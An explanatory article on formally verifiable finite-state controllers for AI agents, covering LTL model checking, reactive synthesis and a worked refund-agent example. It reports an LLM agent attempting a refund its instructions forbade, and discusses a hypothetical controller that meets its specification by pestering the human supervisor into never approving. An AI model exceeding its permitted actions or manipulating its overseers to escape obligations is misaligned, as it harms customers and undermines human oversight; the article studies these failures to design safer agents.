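# Small, formally verifiable controllers for AI agents: synthesis, checking and limits

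## What a finite-state controller is and how it is checked

A finite-state controller is a machine with finitely many memory states that maps each observation to an action and a next memory state. Traffic lights, lifts and communication protocols use such machines. Computer scientists have spent decades developing ways to prove properties of them, largely within formal verification, the mathematical study of whether a system meets a precisely written requirement. Researchers now ask whether such a controller could make, or at least restrict, the decisions of an AI agent, a system that pursues a task by taking one action after another. Many current agents are large language models (LLMs) that call software tools, for instance to look up an order or send money.

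The whole behaviour of a small controller can be inspected. If it has five memory states and ten possible observations, its table has fifty entries. A person can read all fifty, and a program can check every run they permit, including runs that no tester thought of. A neural network has no such table, and written instructions are a weak substitute for one. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a frontier model, as a shop's customer-service agent. Its instructions required refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. When a scripted customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, the model attempted the transfer.

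### The controller, its environment and their product

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines a controller as a tuple (N, n₀, δ, η). N is the finite set of memory states, and n₀ is the initial memory state. The action function δ takes the current memory state and observation and returns an action. The memory update η takes the same pair and returns the next memory state. Both functions can be random, in which case each returns a probability for every possible outcome. In a deterministic controller, one outcome always has probability one.

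Engineers call a controller of this form a Mealy machine, because its action depends on the present observation as well as on memory. In a Moore machine the action depends on the memory state alone. Hudák and colleagues use Mealy machines because they need fewer memory states for the same job. For some jobs a Mealy controller exists but a Moore controller does not. For example, if an agent may pay only while an approval is present, a Moore machine has to commit to paying before it has registered whether the approval is there.

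A finite-state controller's memory can take only finitely many values. A recurrent neural network also has an action function and a memory update, as Hudák and colleagues point out, but its memory is a vector of real numbers and can take infinitely many values. Finite memory makes it possible to calculate a controller's performance exactly. Researchers generally cannot do this for a recurrent network, so they estimate its performance by simulation.

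A controller acts on an environment, so the checker needs a model of that environment too. The model lists the states the environment can be in, what the controller observes in each, and which states can follow under each action. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to LLM agents. A state captures the progress of the task, the agent's memory and the history of its tool calls, and a transition corresponds to an action. Each state has labels, called atomic propositions, for facts relevant to safety, such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded".

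A program checks the product of the two models. A product state is a pair (s, n) of an environment state and a memory state. Write O(s) for what the controller observes in s. From (s, n), the controller takes the action δ(n, O(s)) and changes its memory to n′ = η(n, O(s)), while the environment moves to some state s′ that can follow s under that action, so the next product state is (s′, n′). An environment with 1,000 states and a controller with 5 give a product of at most 5,000 states, and every possible run of the agent in the modelled environment is a path through this finite graph. Hudák and colleagues attach probabilities to the moves because their environments are probabilistic. Checking requirements that must hold on every run only requires knowing which moves are possible.

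Researchers can build a similar graph around an LLM, provided it keeps no memory between steps. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that turns environment states into prompts, parses the model's replies into actions and passes the resulting graph to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems. Storm's result covers the LLM's behavior in those states. The rule behind the LLM's choices remains in the network's weights, rather than in a table as it is for a small controller.

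### Safety, liveness and temporal logic

A specification formally states what the agent must never do and what it must eventually do. This division goes back to work on concurrent programs. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider gave it the form still in use. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. They make a terminating run infinite by repeating its last state forever.

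A safety property is a requirement whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Formally, P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. "Never pay without approval" is a safety property because once an unapproved payment is made, no later event makes the run acceptable. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of steps has at least one continuation in P, so no finite run can violate it. Alpern and Schneider's example is guaranteed service, where every request for service is eventually satisfied. "The customer eventually gets a refund" is another, because however long the customer has waited, the refund might still come. A liveness property therefore sets no deadline. "Pay within thirty days" is a safety property because it is violated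 once thirty days pass without payment.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part of a property P is the smallest safety property S that contains it. The liveness part L is the set of all runs except those in S but outside P, so P consists of exactly the runs in both S and L. If L were not a liveness property, some finite beginning would have all its continuations outside L, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S. The split also matters in practice because the two parts need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a fact that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof has to show that progress towards the good event cannot stall for ever.

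The usual language for such requirements is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for the verification of programs in 1977. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then), and with operators that refer to later steps of a single run. The definitions that Kupferman gives in a survey of automata theory and model checking, with weak until added, come to this:

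| Formula | Name | It holds at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| X ψ | next | ψ holds at the following step |
| ψ U χ | until | χ holds now or at some later step, and ψ holds at every step before that |
| ψ W χ | weak until | ψ U χ holds, or ψ holds from now on for ever |
| F ψ | eventually | ψ holds now or at some later step |
| G ψ | always | ψ holds now and at every later step |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the run's first step. Operators can be nested. For example, GF a means that at every step a holds then or later, so a holds infinitely often, and FG a means that from some step on a always holds. Both ψ U χ (until) and ψ W χ (weak until) require ψ to hold for as long as χ has not yet held. The only difference is that ψ U χ also requires χ to hold eventually, which is a liveness property.

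Because agent sessions end, Dantas and colleagues use finite-trace LTL, which interprets LTL formulas over finite runs. Here F p means that p holds at some point before the session closes, so a session that closes with a request unpaid violates the requirement that it eventually be paid. GF a means only that a holds at the last step. The next example uses the infinite interpretation because its refund service stays open indefinitely.

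### The refund agent

Consider an agent that pays refunds for a shop. At each step it receives two yes-or-no inputs: r, a request arrives, and a, a human supervisor's approval is present. It has one yes-or-no output, p, pay. Three rules govern it:

- The approval rule, G(p → a): the agent pays only at a step where approval is present.
- The duty to pay, G(r → F p): every request leads sooner or later to a payment.
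- The open-request rule, (¬p W r) ∧ G(p → X(¬p W r)): there is no payment without an open request.

The left half of the open-request rule forbids payments from the start until a request arrives. The right half renews the ban after each payment, beginning at the next step. Weak until lifts the ban at the step where r holds, so a request and its payment may occur in the same step. The example is deliberately crude. The supervisor cannot refuse a request, approval is not tied to a particular customer, and requests that accumulate before a payment count as one, because a single payment satisfies the obligation to pay for all of them.

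No controller, however much memory it has, can guarantee these rules as they stand. If a request arrives at the first step and the supervisor never approves anything, the approval rule forbids every payment while the duty to pay requires one. The rules are still consistent, because many runs satisfy all of them, for instance when the supervisor approves each request at once. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi calls a formula satisfiable if some run fulfils it, and realizable if some controller fulfils it whatever the environment does. Realizability can therefore be treated as a game between the controller and the environment. His example is G p when the environment can make p false on its turn, which is satisfiable but not realizable.

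The remedy is an environment assumption, a statement of what the specification takes for granted about the world. Here it is GF a: approval keeps coming, infinitely often. The full specification becomes

GF a → (approval rule ∧ duty to pay ∧ open-request rule).

In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) report that first drafts of specifications are often unrealizable, frequently because an assumption about the environment is missing. They look for assumptions that constrain only the environment and are as weak as possible. By that standard, GF a is stronger than necessary. It would be enough to assume G(r → F a), meaning that every request is eventually followed by an approval, and this would not require the supervisor to approve anything in a month without requests. The example uses GF a because it is shorter.

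Suppose the designer had written down only the approval rule and the duty to pay. A controller with a single memory state meets both by paying whenever approval is present and otherwise doing nothing. It never pays without approval, and since approval keeps coming, a payment eventually follows every request. But it also pays when nobody has asked, so if the supervisor leaves approval on over a weekend with no requests, the controller pays at every step.

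The same problem appears in the literature, where the stock example is an arbiter, a device that shares one resource between two clients. It must never grant both at once, and it must eventually answer each request. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) shows two machines for this specification, one that responds to requests and one that ignores them and alternates grants between the clients. Both are correct, so a checker accepts both. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) similarly compares a machine that issues a grant only when a request is open with another that meets the same formulas. The gap is in the specification, and a person reading the controller is the one likely to notice it, which is an argument for controllers small enough to read.

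Adding the open-request rule rules out every controller with one memory state. Such a controller can react only to the present inputs, so consider what it does when approval is present and no request arrives. If it pays, a run that begins with this input breaks the open-request rule. If it does not pay, let a request arrive without approval at the first step, and from then on let approval be present with no further request. The approval rule prevents a payment at the first step, and the controller withholds payment at all the others, although the assumption GF a holds. Randomness does not help either, since any positive chance of paying in this situation makes a forbidden run possible. The controller has to remember whether a request is open, and for that it needs two memory states, idle and waiting:

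| Memory state | No request, no approval | Approval only | Request only | Request and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle (start) | no payment, stay idle | no payment, stay idle | no payment, go to waiting | pay, stay idle |
| waiting | no payment, stay waiting | pay, go to idle | no payment, stay waiting | pay, go to idle |

These eight entries are the entire agent.

The duty to pay depends on the assumption, as the case of the silent supervisor showed, but the approval rule and the open-request rule do not. If a controller broke either of these two rules at step 100 of some run, the supervisor could still approve at every later step. The assumption would then hold with the rule already broken, so the controller would fail the full specification. Any controller that meets the specification therefore keeps both safety rules even if the supervisor never answers.

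The argument works because no finite stretch of silence refutes GF a. Assumptions that a finite run can violate are riskier. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012) describes an arbiter that may assume its two clients never make requests at the same moment. One machine that satisfies the specification responds to the first simultaneous request by never granting anything again. The specification allows this because its guarantees apply only if the assumption holds. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that a system can also satisfy "assumption implies guarantee" by forcing the environment to violate the assumption. The refund controller cannot influence the supervisor in this model. If the model let it send messages, a controller that pestered the supervisor into ignoring it forever could break the duty to pay and still meet the full specification, because GF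 a would be false.

### Model checking the refund controller

Model checking automatically and exhaustively checks a model of a system against a specification, and returns either a proof or a counterexample run. Here the model is the product of the controller and its environment. The environment can supply any combination of r and a at any step, so it has four states, any of which can come next. The controller has two memory states, so the product has eight states, one for each entry in the table. Each state is labeled with the truth values of r, a and p.

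Checking starts by splitting the specification. The specification says that the assumption implies all three rules, which is equivalent to three separate implications that a program can check one at a time. The most instructive is the implication for the duty to pay, GF a → G(r → F p).

The checker then negates the formula, because a run that satisfies the negation is a counterexample, and the question becomes whether the product contains one. The negation is

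GF a ∧ F(r ∧ G ¬p),

meaning that approval keeps coming and that at some point a request arrives from which step on no payment ever occurs. Next the checker translates the negation into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite graph that reads an infinite run step by step and accepts it if some path through the graph visits an accepting state infinitely often. Three states suffice here:

- In *scan*, where the automaton starts, it may stay at every step. At a step with a request and no payment it may also move to *unpaid*.
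- In *unpaid*, a step with neither payment nor approval leaves it where it is. A step with approval but no payment takes it to *ignored*, the accepting state.
- In *ignored*, a further approval without payment keeps it there, and a step with neither approval nor payment takes it back to *unpaid*.

The states *unpaid* and *ignored* have no transition on a payment, so a path that has left *scan* ends as soon as the agent pays. An accepted run is therefore one in which, after some request, the agent ignores infinitely many approvals and never pays.

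The checker now combines the product with the automaton, which gives at most 8 × 3 = 24 states, and looks for an accepting loop, meaning a path from the start to an accepting state and a path from that state back to itself. Such a loop exists exactly when a counterexample exists. An infinite run that visits accepting states infinitely often must visit one of them twice, because the graph is finite. Conversely, a run that reaches the loop and repeats it forever visits an accepting state infinitely often. Kupferman gives an algorithm that determines whether such a loop exists in time proportional to the size of the graph.

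For the two-state controller, the search is short enough to do by hand. The automaton leaves *scan* only at a step with a request and no payment. Two table entries match this condition, "request only" in idle and "request only" in waiting, and both lead to waiting. In waiting, the controller withholds payment only when approval is absent, and those steps keep it in waiting and the automaton in *unpaid*. As soon as approval appears, the controller pays and the path ends. The search reaches 12 of the 24 combined states, and none of them contains *ignored*, so there is no accepting loop, which proves that the controller meets the duty to pay in runs of every length.

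The safety rules are simpler to check. For the approval rule, the checker looks for a reachable product state with p true and a false, and finds none. For the open-request rule, the invariant is that the memory state is waiting exactly when a request is open. It holds at the start, each of the eight table entries preserves it, and no entry makes the agent pay in idle unless a request arrives in the same step. The one-state controller fails this check with a one-step counterexample in which approval is present and the agent pays, but no request has arrived.

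Now give the two-state controller a plausible fault. Suppose a developer adds a timeout, so that in waiting, a step with neither request nor approval sends the controller back to idle. The approval rule and the open-request rule still hold. The search for the duty to pay, however, returns this run:

| Step | Memory state | Input | Payment | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | idle | request only | no | scan |
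| 2 | waiting | neither | no | unpaid |
| 3 | idle | approval only | no | unpaid |
| 4 and every later step | idle | approval only | no | ignored |

A customer asks for payment, but the supervisor takes one step too long to approve it, and the controller drops the request before the approval arrives. This run is a typical liveness counterexample, a finite lead-in followed by a loop, and the loop in the graph shows that the payment will never come. A tester who watched the faulty agent for a week would see only that the customer had not been paid yet, which does not violate the rule.

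### The cost of a check

The computation needed for such a check grows in proportion to the size of the system model but can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Kupferman gives the size of the combined graph as |K| · 2^O(|ψ|), where |K| is the size of the system model and |ψ| the length of the formula. The exponential factor comes from the automaton, each of whose states stands for a set of subformulas that the rest of the run has to satisfy. A formula with n subformulas has up to 2ⁿ such sets. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, because LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that can be solved with polynomial memory. Vardi reports that researchers nevertheless regard the bound as reasonable, since specifications are usually short. Splitting a specification into rules that are checked separately also helps, because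 the exponential factors for the rules are then added rather than multiplied.

Kupferman observes that in practice the exponential blow-up rarely appears and the linear factor causes the trouble, because real systems are much larger than the formulas about them. For an AI agent, K is the product of the controller and its environment, so a controller with two memory states only doubles the environment's number of states. But an environment described by thirty independent yes-or-no facts already has more than a billion states, and a small controller does not reduce that number.

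With finite memory, the state space doesn't grow with how long the agent runs. Dantas and colleagues report that when researchers check an LLM agent's plan action by action, the state space grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and that existing systems can handle 5 to 30 actions. The refund controller stays within the same eight product states whether it serves three customers or three million, so the same proof covers both.

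## Deriving the controller from the specification

A person wrote the refund controller, and a program then checked it. In reactive synthesis, a program also writes the controller. Given a specification and a list of which variables are inputs and which are outputs, a synthesis tool either constructs a controller that meets the specification whatever the environment does or establishes that no such controller exists. Researchers call such a controller correct by construction. In *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, Pnueli (2006) asked, "Why verify, if we can automatically synthesize a program which is correct by construction?"

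### Church's problem

The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957. As Wolfgang Thomas states it in a tutorial, the task is to find a finite-state procedure that transforms any input sequence, letter by letter, into an output sequence, such that the pair satisfies a given specification. This is difficult because each output may depend only on the inputs so far. Pnueli gives the example of a device that must grant access now if and only if a request comes later. Many runs satisfy this rule, but a device that satisfied it in every run would have to know future requests.

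Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game between the system and its environment. They proved that the winner always has a strategy with finite memory, so if any strategy meets a specification of the kind they considered, some finite-state controller meets it too. These specifications include every LTL formula. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) notes that Church did not explicitly restrict the problem to finite-state systems, and that researchers narrowed it only after this result.

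Büchi and Landweber wrote specifications in monadic second-order logic, which quantifies over points in time and sets of such points. Translating its formulas into automata can take longer than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* describes how temporal logic revived the subject in the 1980s, because LTL takes much less computation to translate. The first attempts treated every satisfiable specification as realizable and extracted a program from a satisfying run. Such a program works only if the environment cooperates. For the refund agent, the program could rely on the supervisor approving each request at once.

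Pnueli and Rosner corrected this in 1988 and 1989. They required the program to meet its specification in every environment, even a hostile one, and showed that synthesis can take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues write in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2011) that synthesis then gained a reputation as "hopelessly intractable". Practical tools followed in the 2000s, when researchers began to look for small controllers or restrict the formulas.

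### From formula to controller

The classical method has five steps, and the refund specification is small enough to take through all of them by hand. Because any controller that meets it keeps the two safety rules even if the supervisor never answers, those rules can stand outside the implication:

approval rule ∧ open-request rule ∧ (GF a → G(r → F p)).

Exactly the same controllers meet this version.

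**Formula to nondeterministic automaton.** The tool builds a Büchi automaton that accepts the runs satisfying the formula. (Model checking used one for the negation.) Three states suffice:

- *Idle*, the start, is accepting and means that no request is open. A request without a payment leads to *waiting*.
- *Waiting* means that a request is open. An approved payment leads back to *idle*. At a step with neither payment nor approval, the automaton may stay or move to *silent*.
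- *Silent* is accepting. It has a single transition, back to itself, at steps with neither payment nor approval.

A payment that breaks a safety rule has no transition, so the path ends there. *Silent* covers runs in which a customer waits forever because the supervisor has stopped approving. These runs satisfy the specification because the assumption GF a fails.

**Nondeterministic to deterministic automaton.** At a step without approval, the automaton in *waiting* has two possible transitions. Which one leads to acceptance depends on whether the supervisor will ever approve again, which cannot be determined at that step. The game therefore needs a deterministic automaton, in which each sequence of moves produces a single path. McNaughton proved in 1966 that a nondeterministic automaton can always be converted to an equivalent deterministic one, and *History-Deterministic Parity Automata*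 (2025) calls this result the crucial ingredient of Büchi and Landweber's solution. Safra gave an optimal construction in 1988.

A deterministic Büchi automaton cannot express every LTL formula, and it cannot express this one. Tools use the parity condition instead. Each state has a number, its color, and a run is accepting if the smallest color that occurs infinitely often is even. For the refund specification, four states are enough:

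| State | Color | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| idle (start) | 0 | No request is open |
| passed over | 1 | A request is open, and the last step brought approval but no payment |
| waiting | 2 | A request is open, and the last step brought no approval |
| broken | 1 | The agent has broken a safety rule; the automaton stays here for ever |

The colors replace *silent* and do not depend on future events. If the agent keeps returning to *idle*, the smallest recurring color is 0 and the automaton accepts the run. If a request stays open while approvals keep coming, the smallest recurring color is 1 and the automaton rejects the run. If a request stays open and approvals stop, only color 2 recurs and the automaton accepts the run.

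The automaton defines a game between the environment and the controller. In each round the environment chooses r and a, the controller chooses p, and the automaton takes the matching transition. The game has 4 positions where the environment moves, one for each automaton state, and 16 where the controller moves, one for each combination of a state and an input. The controller wins a play if the play's colors satisfy the parity condition.

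In a parity game, one player always has a winning strategy that depends only on the current position, and an algorithm can compute which player wins from each position. Here the environment wins from *broken* whatever it does, so the controller must avoid every payment that leads there. This leaves it no choice at 7 of its other 12 positions. At the remaining 5, approval is present and a request is open or just arriving. If the controller pays at all five, the play never enters *passed over* or *broken*, so color 1 never occurs and the controller wins.

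The strategy becomes a finite-state machine whose memory states are the automaton states and whose action for each input is given by the strategy. Plays from the start reach only *idle* and *waiting*, and the resulting table matches the handwritten controller in every entry.

Another strategy also wins. When a request and an approval arrive together in *idle*, the controller can withhold payment and pay at the next approval. The rules allow this because approvals keep coming. (At the other four positions, withholding payment loses, because the environment can keep forcing the play back to the same position.) The solver may therefore return a machine that makes a customer wait for a second approval. A designer who wants to prevent this can add G((r ∧ a) → p), which requires immediate payment whenever a request and an approval coincide.

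Current tools still follow this route, but they interleave the steps. SemML 2.0 (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) alternates between building the automaton and trying to solve the game, because often only a small part of the automaton affects the outcome. A machine-learned model suggests which part to build next. The game solver can return several acceptable moves for one position, like the free choice in the refund game. The tool then searches the permitted combinations for a small Mealy machine. If the specification is unrealizable, the tool can return a winning strategy for the environment. For the refund rules without GF a, that strategy would be to send one request and never approve anything.

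### Bounded synthesis

The classical method often returns a larger machine than necessary, because it takes the controller's memory states from the automaton. In bounded synthesis, the designer instead fixes the number of memory states k and uses a constraint solver to check whether any controller with k states meets the specification. If none does, the designer increases k by one and tries again. The first controller found this way has the fewest possible memory states.

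The method needs only a nondeterministic automaton for the negated specification, so it avoids the computationally intensive conversion to a deterministic one. Five states are enough for the refund specification. *Closed* (the start state) and *open* track whether a request is open. *Unpaid* and *ignored* work as they did in model checking, except that the automaton can move straight to *ignored* when a request arrives with approval but gets no payment. Any payment that breaks a safety rule leads to *broken*, which has transitions only to itself. *Ignored* and *broken* are the rejecting states, and a controller is correct if no run visits either infinitely often.

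*Encodings of Bounded Synthesis* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2018) explains how a solver can check this one step at a time. The solver assigns a natural number to every reachable pair of a memory state and an automaton state. The number must not fall along any transition, and it must rise if the transition enters a rejecting state. A loop through a rejecting state would require a number to be greater than itself, so a valid assignment exists only if there is no such loop. If there is none, giving each pair the largest number of rejecting states on any path to it produces a valid assignment.

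With k = 1, the constraints lead back to the earlier argument against a single memory state, here called m. It turned on what the controller does when approval is present without a request, and the contradiction now shows up in the numbers:

- If it pays, the first step can lead from (m, closed) to (m, broken). That pair leads to itself through a rejecting state, so its number would have to be greater than itself.
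- If it does not pay, let a request arrive without approval. Paying now would lead to (m, broken) again, so the controller withholds payment and the product reaches (m, unpaid). An approval without a new request then leads to (m, ignored), and another one leads to (m, ignored) again. Its number, too, would have to exceed itself.

Both options fail, so the constraints have no solution.

With k = 2 the solver has 34 yes-or-no variables, plus the binary digits of the numbers. Sixteen of the 34 encode the memory updates (two memory states, four inputs, two possible targets), eight encode the payments, and ten encode which pairs are reachable. The two-state controller satisfies the constraints. It reaches only the pairs (idle, closed), (waiting, open) and (waiting, unpaid). None of them contains a rejecting state, so all three can have the number 0.

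The machine that makes the customer wait for a second approval also fits within two states. It reaches (waiting, ignored), which needs the number 1 because the controller has ignored one approval. Capping all numbers at 0 would exclude this machine and leave only controllers that pay at the first opportunity. Faymonville and colleagues note that some synthesis tools use only such a cap and do not fix the number of memory states.

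The savings in size can be considerable. *Reactive Synthesis* compares three machines for one component of the controller of the AMBA bus, an open standard for communication between the parts of a chip. The game-based method produced a machine with 14 states and 61 cycles, where a cycle is a path through distinct states back to its start. Bounded synthesis produced one with 7 states and 19 cycles, and a variant that also limits the number of cycles produced one with 7 states and 7 cycles. A person tracing every cycle has far less to read in the third machine.

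If the search fails for a given k, a larger controller may still exist, since some formulas need doubly exponentially many states. But for someone who wants at most ten states, failure at every k up to ten is a complete answer. A more serious drawback is that the smallest controller tends to exploit gaps in the specification. Without the open-request rule, for instance, the search would stop at k = 1 and return the controller that pays even when nobody has asked.

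### The GR(1) fragment

The other way to make synthesis practical is to restrict the formulas. GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, is a fragment of LTL built around one implication:

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

Each pᵢ and qⱼ is a condition on the variables, with no temporal operators. If all the assumptions p₁ to pₘ recur for ever, all the goals q₁ to qₙ must too. Besides this implication, a specification can fix how the environment and the controller start and which steps each may take. According to *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026), the controller has to achieve its recurring goals only if the environment starts as assumed, keeps to its permitted steps and fulfils each of its recurring assumptions.

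The duty to pay, G(r → F p), does not have this form, but a helper variable brings it in. Let u ("unpaid") be an additional output that is true at a step exactly if there was no payment at that step and either a request arrived or u was true at the step before. Now every request leads to a payment exactly if u is false infinitely often, and the implication becomes

GF a → GF ¬u.

The other two rules restrict single steps. The agent may pay only if a holds, and only if r holds or u was true at the previous step.

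Synthesis takes O(mnN²) symbolic steps, where m is the number of assumptions, n is the number of goals and N is the number of states in the design. In one symbolic step, the tool computes all states from which the controller can force the next state into a given set. The refund design has four yes-or-no variables, so it has at most 16 states. With one assumption and one goal, mnN² is at most 256.

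*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes the algorithm as a triply nested fixpoint, meaning three nested loops that each repeat until their result stops changing. The outer loop starts with all states and removes those from which the controller cannot keep reaching its goals. The middle loop collects states with a guaranteed route to the next goal. The inner loop adds states where the controller may stay because an assumption remains false. For the refund agent, those are the states where a customer is waiting and no approval is present.

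The restriction to a single implication rules out some natural requirements. Suppose two supervisors, A and B, are each responsible for a different group of customers. The natural requirement has one implication for each: if A keeps approving, A's customers get their money, and the same for B. GR(1) cannot express this conjunction. It can express that if both keep approving, both groups get paid, but then the agent would not have to pay A's customers if B stopped approving. Bloem and colleagues acknowledge the limit and argue that it rarely matters, because engineers naturally split many specifications into assumptions and guarantees. They demonstrate this on a buffer design from IBM and an arbiter for an AMBA bus. *Spectra* (2019), which introduces a specification language based on GR(1), reports that the fragment covers most of the well-known LTL specification patterns.

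A GR(1) controller can still satisfy the implication by preventing an assumption from holding, as the refund agent could by pestering the supervisor until they stop replying. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck observe in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) that synthesis tools often produce such strategies. Their algorithm builds only controllers that always let the environment fulfil its recurring assumptions. It adds a fourth nested loop, but its running time grows at the same rate as that of standard GR(1) synthesis.

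### Synthesized machines that steer agents

Roboticists adopted these methods early. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) derives robot controllers from GR(1) formulas, and the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes logics that researchers have since designed for robot tasks. One of these logics can express the requirement that a robot service several places in sequence, each for a specified duration within a specified time window.

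LTL needs yes-or-no inputs, which a robot's sensors can often supply, but an agent that converses with people receives text. Temporal Stream Logic (TSL), which Finkbeiner, Klein and colleagues introduced in 2019, handles such data by separating it from control. Its formulas contain predicates that test data, such as "the player is in a cave", and updates that apply a function to data, such as "set the story passage to the result of *toCave*". The synthesis tool looks for a controller that satisfies the formula whatever these predicates and functions compute. Because TSL allows data of any type, no algorithm can decide for every TSL formula whether a controller exists.

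Rothkopf, Zeng and Santolucito (2025), in *Procedural Adherence and Interpretability Through Neuro-Symbolic Generative Agents*, used TSL to control an agent that writes choose-your-own-adventure stories. The black boxes are calls to a language model, GPT-4. In one specification, the player may not enter a cave before visiting a market, and the story must return to both places again and again. Each turn has four steps:

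1. GPT-4, acting as an evaluator, reads the previous passage and answers yes-or-no questions, for instance whether the main character is in a cave.
2. The controller takes these answers and its memory state, and selects an instruction such as "compose a passage where the reader encounters a cave".
3. GPT-4, acting as a writer, receives the player's message, the instruction and a summary of the story so far.
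4. The player sees the new passage, and the cycle starts again.

For this specification, the tool produced a five-state machine, written as a short series of if-statements in JavaScript. The experiments used slightly longer rules. On each task, Rothkopf and colleagues played 75 games of 20 turns with the automaton-led agent and 75 with GPT-4 alone, which received the rules as written instructions. Any game with a violation counted as a failure.

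| Rules | Memory states | Games without violation, with automaton | Games without violation, GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave only after town and market | 8 | 96% | 86.6% |
| The same, and the story starts in a forest | 9 | 96% | 89.3% |
| Cave only after town and market, and a visit to a town after three safe choices | 16 | 98.7% | 14.7% |
| All of these rules | 17 | 97.3% | 16% |

The large differences in the lower half come mostly from counting errors. GPT-4 on its own had to keep count of the player's safe choices, and miscounting caused 101 of its violations, against 43 from other errors. In the automaton-led agent, program code kept the count. Any program with a counter would have removed these errors, with or without synthesis. The upper half therefore gives a better estimate of the automaton's contribution, about 7 to 9 percentage points. Rothkopf and colleagues also caution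 that their written instructions may not have matched the formal rules exactly. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and these figures can't be used to estimate the gap with a current model.

The guarantee covers only the controller's choice of instructions, which fitted the specification every time. Rothkopf and colleagues call this procedural adherence. The remaining failures occurred in 9 of 300 games, when GPT-4 wrote a passage that broke a rule, for example by placing the player in a cave too early. The specification doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the player is in a cave if and only if the previous instruction asked for one. In the published code, the controller therefore has no branch for an evaluator's report of a cave while it is waiting for the player to reach a market. After such a report, it selects no new instruction.

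*Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) obtains the specification itself from recorded behavior. It learns TSL formulas for finite runs, including the functions that explain how variables change. As a next step, it proposes an agent that generates its own runs, extracts a specification from them and refines its behavior through synthesis. *Research Vision* (2025) plans to apply reactive synthesis to teams of agents in a game of cops and robbers. Because TSL makes some requirements awkward to state, it chooses a different extension of LTL, one whose formulas can refer directly to numbers and other data.

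Language models have begun to compete with synthesis algorithms. In the experiments of *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026), a language model writes the finite-state machine and a model checker tests it against the formula. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports that large reasoning models outperform dedicated tools. This weakens the link between synthesis and correctness by construction, because a machine that passes the check is just as trustworthy even if an unreliable method produced it. The classical method keeps one advantage, which is that it proves when no controller exists, while a language model's failure to find one does not.

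### What the specification has to carry

Advocates of synthesis claim that people can read the resulting controller and that a proof covers every run of it. Developers can also analyze the controller to explain its behavior. Rothkopf and colleagues describe a developer who wonders why a game's story never reaches a cave. An existing algorithm uses the controller and the game's log to find the cause, which is that the player has never been in a market. If a refund had not arrived, the same analysis would show that no approval had come since the request.

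Synthesis also exposes mistakes in the specification before anyone deploys an agent. Pnueli gives the example of an arbiter whose rules look reasonable but are unrealizable because clients don't have to return the resource. Similarly, if two developers' requirements conflict, synthesis will fail because no controller can meet both. A language model given both sets of instructions will still produce some output, which may not mention the conflict.

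Synthesis requires every expectation to be in the specification. A programmer writing the refund agent by hand would pay an approved request at once without being told to, but a game solver may produce a controller that waits until the next approval to pay. The refund rules also do not cover amounts or recipients, because p only records whether a payment occurs. A controller can satisfy all the rules while the software that carries out its payments sends the wrong sum to the wrong person. Covering amounts and recipients requires more variables, and each one enlarges the state space.

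Defenders can reply that prompts and handwritten code have the same gaps, only harder to see. Bloem and colleagues found the specifications for their hardware designs compact and easy to read, and Rothkopf and colleagues spent less time on their TSL rules than on getting tolerable behavior from written instructions. But they are experts in these logics, and they cite studies showing that other people find temporal logic hard to use. Tools such as NL2LTL and nl2spec, listed in a survey by Dantas and colleagues, are meant to help by translating English requirements into LTL, but if the translation is wrong, synthesis produces a controller that provably meets the wrong specification.

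## Training an agent first and extracting a controller to check

A synthesis tool enforces only what the specification states, so if the specification leaves out prompt payment, the controller may pay late. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, often produces such behavior without an explicit rule. Suppose a simulated shop gives one point for each paid request, and each step of delay multiplies that point's value by 0.995. Paying at the first approval then earns more than waiting for the second, so the trained agent pays promptly. But the agent will also pay without approval if that earns points, and a person can't tell from its neural network's weights whether it does so.

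The second view of how to get a trustworthy controller therefore divides the work. Learning finds good behavior, and a checker examines the result afterwards. The process is a loop:

1. Train a recurrent neural network in a simulator.
2. Build a finite-state controller that imitates the network. This step is called extraction.
3. Form the product of the controller and the model of the environment.
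4. Compute the controller's exact performance, or find a run that breaks a rule. If the result is not good enough, adjust the training and start again.

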